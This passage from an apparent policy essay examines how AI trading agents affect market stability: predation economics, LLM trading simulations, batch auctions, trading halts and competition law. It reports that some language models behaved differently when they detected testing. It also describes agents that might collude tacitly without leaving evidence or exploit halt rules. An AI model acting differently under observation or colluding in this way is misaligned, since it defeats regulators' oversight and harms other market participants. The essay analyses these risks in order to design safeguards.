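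Hall recommends stress tests that look for both losses and hidden tendencies to amplify shocks. He wants firms to repeat them, because an agent may forget what it learned or change as it adapts to other agents. Brunnermeier gives a reason for caution about the results, citing experiments in which some language models behaved differently when they detected signs of monitoring or testing. A trading agent that could tell a simulated crash from a real one might keep buying in the simulation but sell in the real crash.

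## What happens when traders' objectives differ and market rules change

A developer can choose the objective of its own agents, but those agents share the market with people, funds that need cash and software built for quick profits. The argument's fifth premise is that these other traders do not undo the agents' restraint. If they do, authorities might still restore it by changing the market's rules.

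### A newcomer that earns more

Suppose the payoffs in the predation game are quarterly returns: 3% each if both traders hold back, 1% each if both prey, and 5% for a lone predator and 0% for its victim. Many traders play the game on an anonymous exchange, each meeting the others in proportion to the money those others manage. Agents with short horizons then arrive and prey on everyone. They manage 10% of the money, and restrained traders manage the other 90%.

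A restrained trader earns 3% in nine encounters out of ten and nothing in the tenth, or 2.7% on average. A newcomer earns 5% in nine encounters and 1% in the tenth, or 4.6% on average. The restrained traders don't know which orders came from the newcomers, so they can't retaliate, and a higher discount factor (ρ) would not help them.

Suppose investors move 5% of the restrained funds' money to the predators for every percentage point those funds lag in a quarter. The table includes only these transfers, not the funds' own growth.

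| Time since the newcomers arrived | Money with restrained traders | Restrained traders' quarterly return | Predators' quarterly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| One year | 62% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Two years | 45% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Three years | 34% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The predatory traders earn more than the restrained traders every quarter, so investors move their money to the predatory funds. This gradually leaves fewer restrained traders to exploit, and after three years the predatory traders earn less than the restrained traders did at the start. Although each investor chose the funds with the better record, their combined moves reduce the average return on their money from 2.9% to 1.9%.

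Slower transfers would delay this outcome but not reverse it, because predators earn more than restrained agents in this game regardless of how many predators there are. The restrained agents may value profits decades away, but investors who judge them on quarterly results decide how much money they can trade.

### Patient money in a panic

The example has no crises, which is when the restrained funds should profit from their patience. Suppose they keep a third of their money in cash, and a share falls from $100 to $80 in a panic before recovering. Buying at $80 earns them 25% on that third, or about 8% on the whole fund. That makes up for lagging by 1.9 points each quarter for a little over four quarters, so panics would have to come about once a year for these funds to keep up.

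The patient funds do much better if the panic also hurts the predators. If the predators have borrowed money and lose a fifth of their capital, the patient funds gain about 28 points on them, enough to make up for nearly 15 quarters. Real panics have offered such profits. For example, the shares that short-horizon investors sold after Lehman's failure had recovered by the 25th week.

But 15 quarters is a long time to ask investors to wait. If they move their money as in the table, the restrained funds hold only about a third of the market's capital after three years, so they can buy correspondingly less when the panic comes. A firm that trades its own money, or whose investors have agreed to stay for years, avoids this problem.

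Long-term investors can therefore survive alongside predatory traders if their own funding is also long-term. But their survival is not enough to establish the fifth premise, because a fund that makes its best profits in panics has little reason to prevent them. In the gilt crisis, the hedge funds with money to spare waited for the bottom before buying. Such funds may shorten market falls without making them less frequent.

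### A steady model among trend-followers

Agents may also give up restraint without losing any investors, because the traders around them make it unprofitable. Two of the advanced models in Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, did this when the other traders followed trends. Each traded alongside five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that reliably creates bubbles.

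GPT-5 Mini gradually switched from forecasting the true value to following the trend, and its caution dampened the price swings. It earned an average of 320 per period, while the Qwen traders in the same market earned 406. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the other traders' forecasts and adjusted its own to match. It made the bubbles shorter and sharper, and earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 388 for its Qwen rivals.

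An investor choosing between the two strategies on past results would pick the one that made the market less stable. The experiment rewarded agents for accurate forecasts rather than for trading profits, so it doesn't show how much money such a strategy would make in a real market.

### AI traders and people

Many of the other traders will be human, and if AI agents always beat them, they might leave the market before they have much effect on it. Dou, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Trading*, use a theoretical model to compare what people and AI traders earn. Each person in the model receives a private, imperfect signal of an asset's value. The least sophisticated people trade on their own signal and ignore what the price reveals about other people's signals. The most sophisticated also use that information, and anticipate how the AI traders will respond to the price.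 The AI traders have no signals and learn how much to buy or sell at each price through Q-learning.

The most sophisticated people always earn more than the AI traders. The AI traders learn from a price that reflects the average person's information mixed with noise, while the most sophisticated people also have their own information.

The least sophisticated people lose to AI only under narrow conditions. In the paper's illustration, they make up 30% of traders, another 30% are highly sophisticated and 40% are AI, and the asset's value has a standard deviation of 1. By the paper's formulas, AI can beat the least sophisticated people if the noise in trading has a standard deviation below 0.15, and never does if it is above 0.30. Even with little noise, AI wins only when people's signals are moderately precise, because people with very precise signals know more than the price can reveal, and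 very vague signals leave too little information in the price for AI to learn from.

AI traders also reduce one another's profits by converging on the same trading rule, even though they start with different settings. As more of them use the rule, each trader's profit falls towards zero.

No trader in this model is large enough to move the price alone, so none can prey on others, collude or hold back for the market's sake, and the model doesn't test restraint directly. It suggests that well-informed people will remain in the market, where they are well placed to exploit agents that trade too gently. In the earlier simulations of collusion, the agents left the price below the asset's value, and an informed person could have profited by buying more. That would have moved the price closer to the asset's value, but the same person could also prey on a distressed fund that the agents were sparing.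 AI traders that read the news would have their own information, so the human advantage may be smaller than the model implies.

### Auctions in place of continuous trading

If some traders will always exploit restraint, a regulator can try to make exploitation less profitable. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. When news comes out, market makers race to change their quotes before other traders can trade against the old ones. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, point out that if ten equally fast traders see the same news and one of them is the market maker, the market maker loses the race nine times out of ten. It has to charge everyone more to cover those losses.

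A frequent batch auction collects orders over a short interval and then fills them at a single price. Suppose three traders each want to sell 100 shares, and buyers will take the first hundred at $99, the next at $98 and the last at $97. In continuous trading, the fastest seller gets $99 and the slowest gets $97. In a batch auction, all three get $97, so none gains by being a fraction of a second faster. They can still gain by selling in an earlier auction than the others, so they still rush to sell first.

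The best evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which made the opposite change on 23 March 2020, switching from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. Indriawan and his co-authors compared its 100 largest stocks with Korean ones, partly to allow for the start of the pandemic. Market makers lost more to better-informed or faster traders after the switch, and trading costs rose in the most heavily traded stocks. In the least traded of the 100, other savings cancelled out the increase. Some measures of price accuracy improved and others got worse.

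*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites a newer study of the same switch, in which Lee and colleagues found that liquidity and price accuracy improved in small and mid-sized companies' shares. Together, the two studies suggest that batch auctions help most in busy stocks and may do harm in quiet ones. Forced sales move prices most in quiet stocks, so batch auctions may be least effective where destabilising trades do most damage.

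In Europe, these auctions run alongside continuous trading. Their use grew between 2022 and 2025, according to *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026). *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links them to lower losses for market makers, though the benefit was too small to offset other trading restrictions.

Batching addresses races that last fractions of a second, but most destabilising episodes last much longer. The E-mini fell for 13 minutes in 2010, long enough for 156 auctions at Taiwan's old five-second interval. Batching would hardly affect a predatory trader that sells alongside its victim for a whole day.

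Brunnermeier suggests combining batch auctions with random clearing times and less detailed public data, so that colluding traders can't quickly identify and punish any who defect. He has not tested these proposals. Delay alone would do little against patient agents. In the predation game, a victim that took ten weeks to notice an attack could still deter a trader with a weekly ρ of at least 0.93. With a daily ρ of 0.99, an attack would become profitable only if the delay reached 69 trading days. The same applies to a speculator tempted to leave a joint bubble early, so holding auctions a few seconds apart would not break up the scheme.

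### Hiding who traded

Data that hide a deviation altogether disrupt collusion more than data that arrive late, since the agents in the earlier low-noise simulations stopped colluding once they could not see last period's price. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites a theoretical study by Zhang in which carefully chosen noise in shared market data disrupts coordination but leaves the data useful. Too much noise could backfire, because noisy trading led the simulated agents to give up on large orders by mistake, which also raised their profits.

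Large batteries in Australia's electricity market buy power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, and their owners rely on bidding software from a few providers. In July 2025, a reform made public how much energy the batteries in each region were storing. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) found that the reform made batteries respond better to shortages, but also made the bids of rival batteries using the same software move more closely together.

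Coarseness in other parts of a market can have the opposite effect. Cartea finds in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets* that a large tick size (the smallest allowed step between prices) obstructs competition between learning market makers. A smaller tick size lowers costs for their customers.

For the argument about long-term objectives, the main difficulty with hiding trades is that helpful and harmful arrangements both depend on traders being able to watch one another. Let q be the chance in each period that a trader notices its partner's betrayal, and suppose the betrayer carries on until then. With c, d and p as the profits from cooperating, betraying and mutual punishment, cooperation lasts if

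ρ ≥ (d − c)/[(d − c) + q · (c − p)]

In the predation game these profits are 3, 5 and 1, and in the manipulation game they are 4, 6 and 2. Both games give the same condition, ρ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The lowest ρ that meets it is 0.5 if traders always notice, 0.67 if they notice half the time and 0.91 if they notice one time in ten. If agents have a ρ of 0.9, a regulator could end joint bubbles by reducing q below about 11%, but this would also end the restraint that protects a distressed trader.

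A regulator could keep full records for itself while showing traders very little. It could then punish manipulation, which is illegal. But selling alongside a distressed fund is usually legal, so the regulator couldn't punish it, and other traders would see too little to retaliate. The regulator would need a new penalty, such as the harm charge, to replace that retaliation.

A fine of more than 2 for attacking a restrained trader would turn the predation game into a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other, as in the fund example. Rivals would no longer need to watch each other, because nobody would gain by attacking a restrained trader. Han (2022), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, found that Q-learning market makers can learn to cooperate without communication when their payoffs have this form. However, mutual predation would remain an equilibrium,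 and the regulator would have to detect attacks reliably enough for the fine to deter them.

### Separate venues and trading halts

Brunnermeier's main structural proposal is to split the market into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast, AI-dominated trading. Each would be less liquid in normal times, but people could keep trading if the AI venue failed, and they would keep the skills to do so.

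The slow human venue would need to set its own prices, because if it copied them from the AI venue, it would copy that venue's crashes too. Aldridge reports that a 2019 review by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found that 99.9% of orders in European periodic auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. Traders active in both the human and AI venues could also spread a price fall from one to the other.

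Trading halts, a more familiar safeguard, give people time to work out what has happened and bring in money. Brunnermeier accepts that they have helped to contain flash crashes. Many pension schemes lacked time in the gilt crisis, but a halt would have helped them only if lenders had also postponed their demands for collateral.

He worries that AI traders would learn to exploit the halt rule. One danger is the magnet effect, in which traders sell early because they expect a halt. Suppose trading in a share stops if its price falls to $90, and the price is now $91. A fund that needs cash today would lose $5 a share if a halt trapped it until tomorrow. If it sees a 40% chance of a halt, waiting costs it $2 a share on average, so it sells now unless it expects the price to rise by more than that. Its sale brings the halt closer and gives other sellers more reason to hurry. Agents might also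 trigger a halt deliberately to lock out rivals, or build positions to profit when trading reopens. A longer horizon would make these plans more attractive if the profit came after the halt.

He is more sceptical of a switch that turns off all AI trading, which he calls an illusion because people could not replace the lost liquidity. A separate venue for human traders would make the threat to use the switch more credible, since essential trading could move there.

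### Requiring different models

A regulator could instead require firms to use different kinds of AI. Brunnermeier argues that this variety would make collusion less natural, since the tendency to coordinate depends on the type of model, as the experiments on runs found. But Goldstein said in Wharton's interview that collusion doesn't require similar algorithms.

Mixing different models doesn't guarantee stable prices either. In Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets, bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. In some runs the price was calm for the first 25 periods and unstable afterwards, so a short trial could make a mixed market look more stable than it is.

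A limit on any one software provider's share may be more useful. Eschenbaum found that batteries passed up profitable sales in the evening peak when those sales would have reduced the profits of rival-owned batteries using the same software. They behaved almost as if their owners had pooled their profits, which cost consumers about $5.5 million a year. The test found this only where the provider controlled more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. A supervisor that looked only at ownership would have missed the problem. The 30% threshold comes from one electricity market and two software providers, so a financial regulator could not simply adopt it.

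### Whether firms may agree to hold back

Large dealers, or their agents, might come to an understanding that none of them will sell while a distressed rival is selling. Competition law would treat this very differently depending on how they reached it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act applies to agreements, and firms can behave alike without agreeing to. Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers concerted practices, in which firms knowingly replace competition with cooperation, usually after some contact. A message promising to hold back if others do the same could bring the firms within either law. If their agents learned the same restraint from prices alone, the firms would probably fall outside both.

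Goldstein notes that such agents might leave none of the usual evidence of communication or intent. Even so, price patterns can reveal an unwritten arrangement. Han cites Christie and Schultz's 1994 finding that Nasdaq market makers avoided quotes in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide.

Explicit coordination may therefore carry the most legal risk, even though it would be the easiest kind to supervise. Dealers who wrote down a crisis agreement and showed it to a regulator would create evidence against themselves, while agents that avoided harming one another and overcharged everyone else, without ever communicating, would leave very little evidence.

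Dealers who coordinate to prevent a crash might still break competition law. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that Irish beef processors' plan to reduce excess capacity in a struggling industry had an anti-competitive object, regardless of why they adopted it. EU law can exempt an agreement whose benefits reach consumers, if the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. Dealers could argue that preventing a crash benefits everyone. But in Carlin and colleagues' model, restraint lets the large traders charge outsiders more for handling urgent sales, and a court would have to weigh that cost against the benefit of fewer crashes.

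Market-abuse law raises separate problems. EU and UK rules forbid trading that gives misleading signals or holds a price at an artificial level, and they also cover collaboration to dominate supply or demand. Not selling doesn't fit easily into these categories, though a joint plan to support a price might. Traders can also hold back for a distressed rival only if they know it is in distress, and a dealer that tells others about a client's pending orders may be unlawfully disclosing inside information.

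Regulators had not yet clarified how existing rules apply to AI trading, according to Wharton's interview with Dou and Goldstein. Brunnermeier raises the possibility of making firms liable for collusive outcomes and requiring them to prove their innocence, since there may be no messages or intentions to find. A firm whose agent held back from selling in a crisis would then have to show that this made sense whatever its rivals did. This would be easy if the agent kept its shares because it expected the price to recover, but much harder if it held back only because rivals would otherwise retaliate, which is why patient traders show restraint in the predation game.

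The authorities could remove some of this risk by ordering the restraint themselves, for example through a trading halt or a temporary limit on sales. The firms would then be obeying a public rule rather than relying on a private understanding whose legality they might have to defend later.
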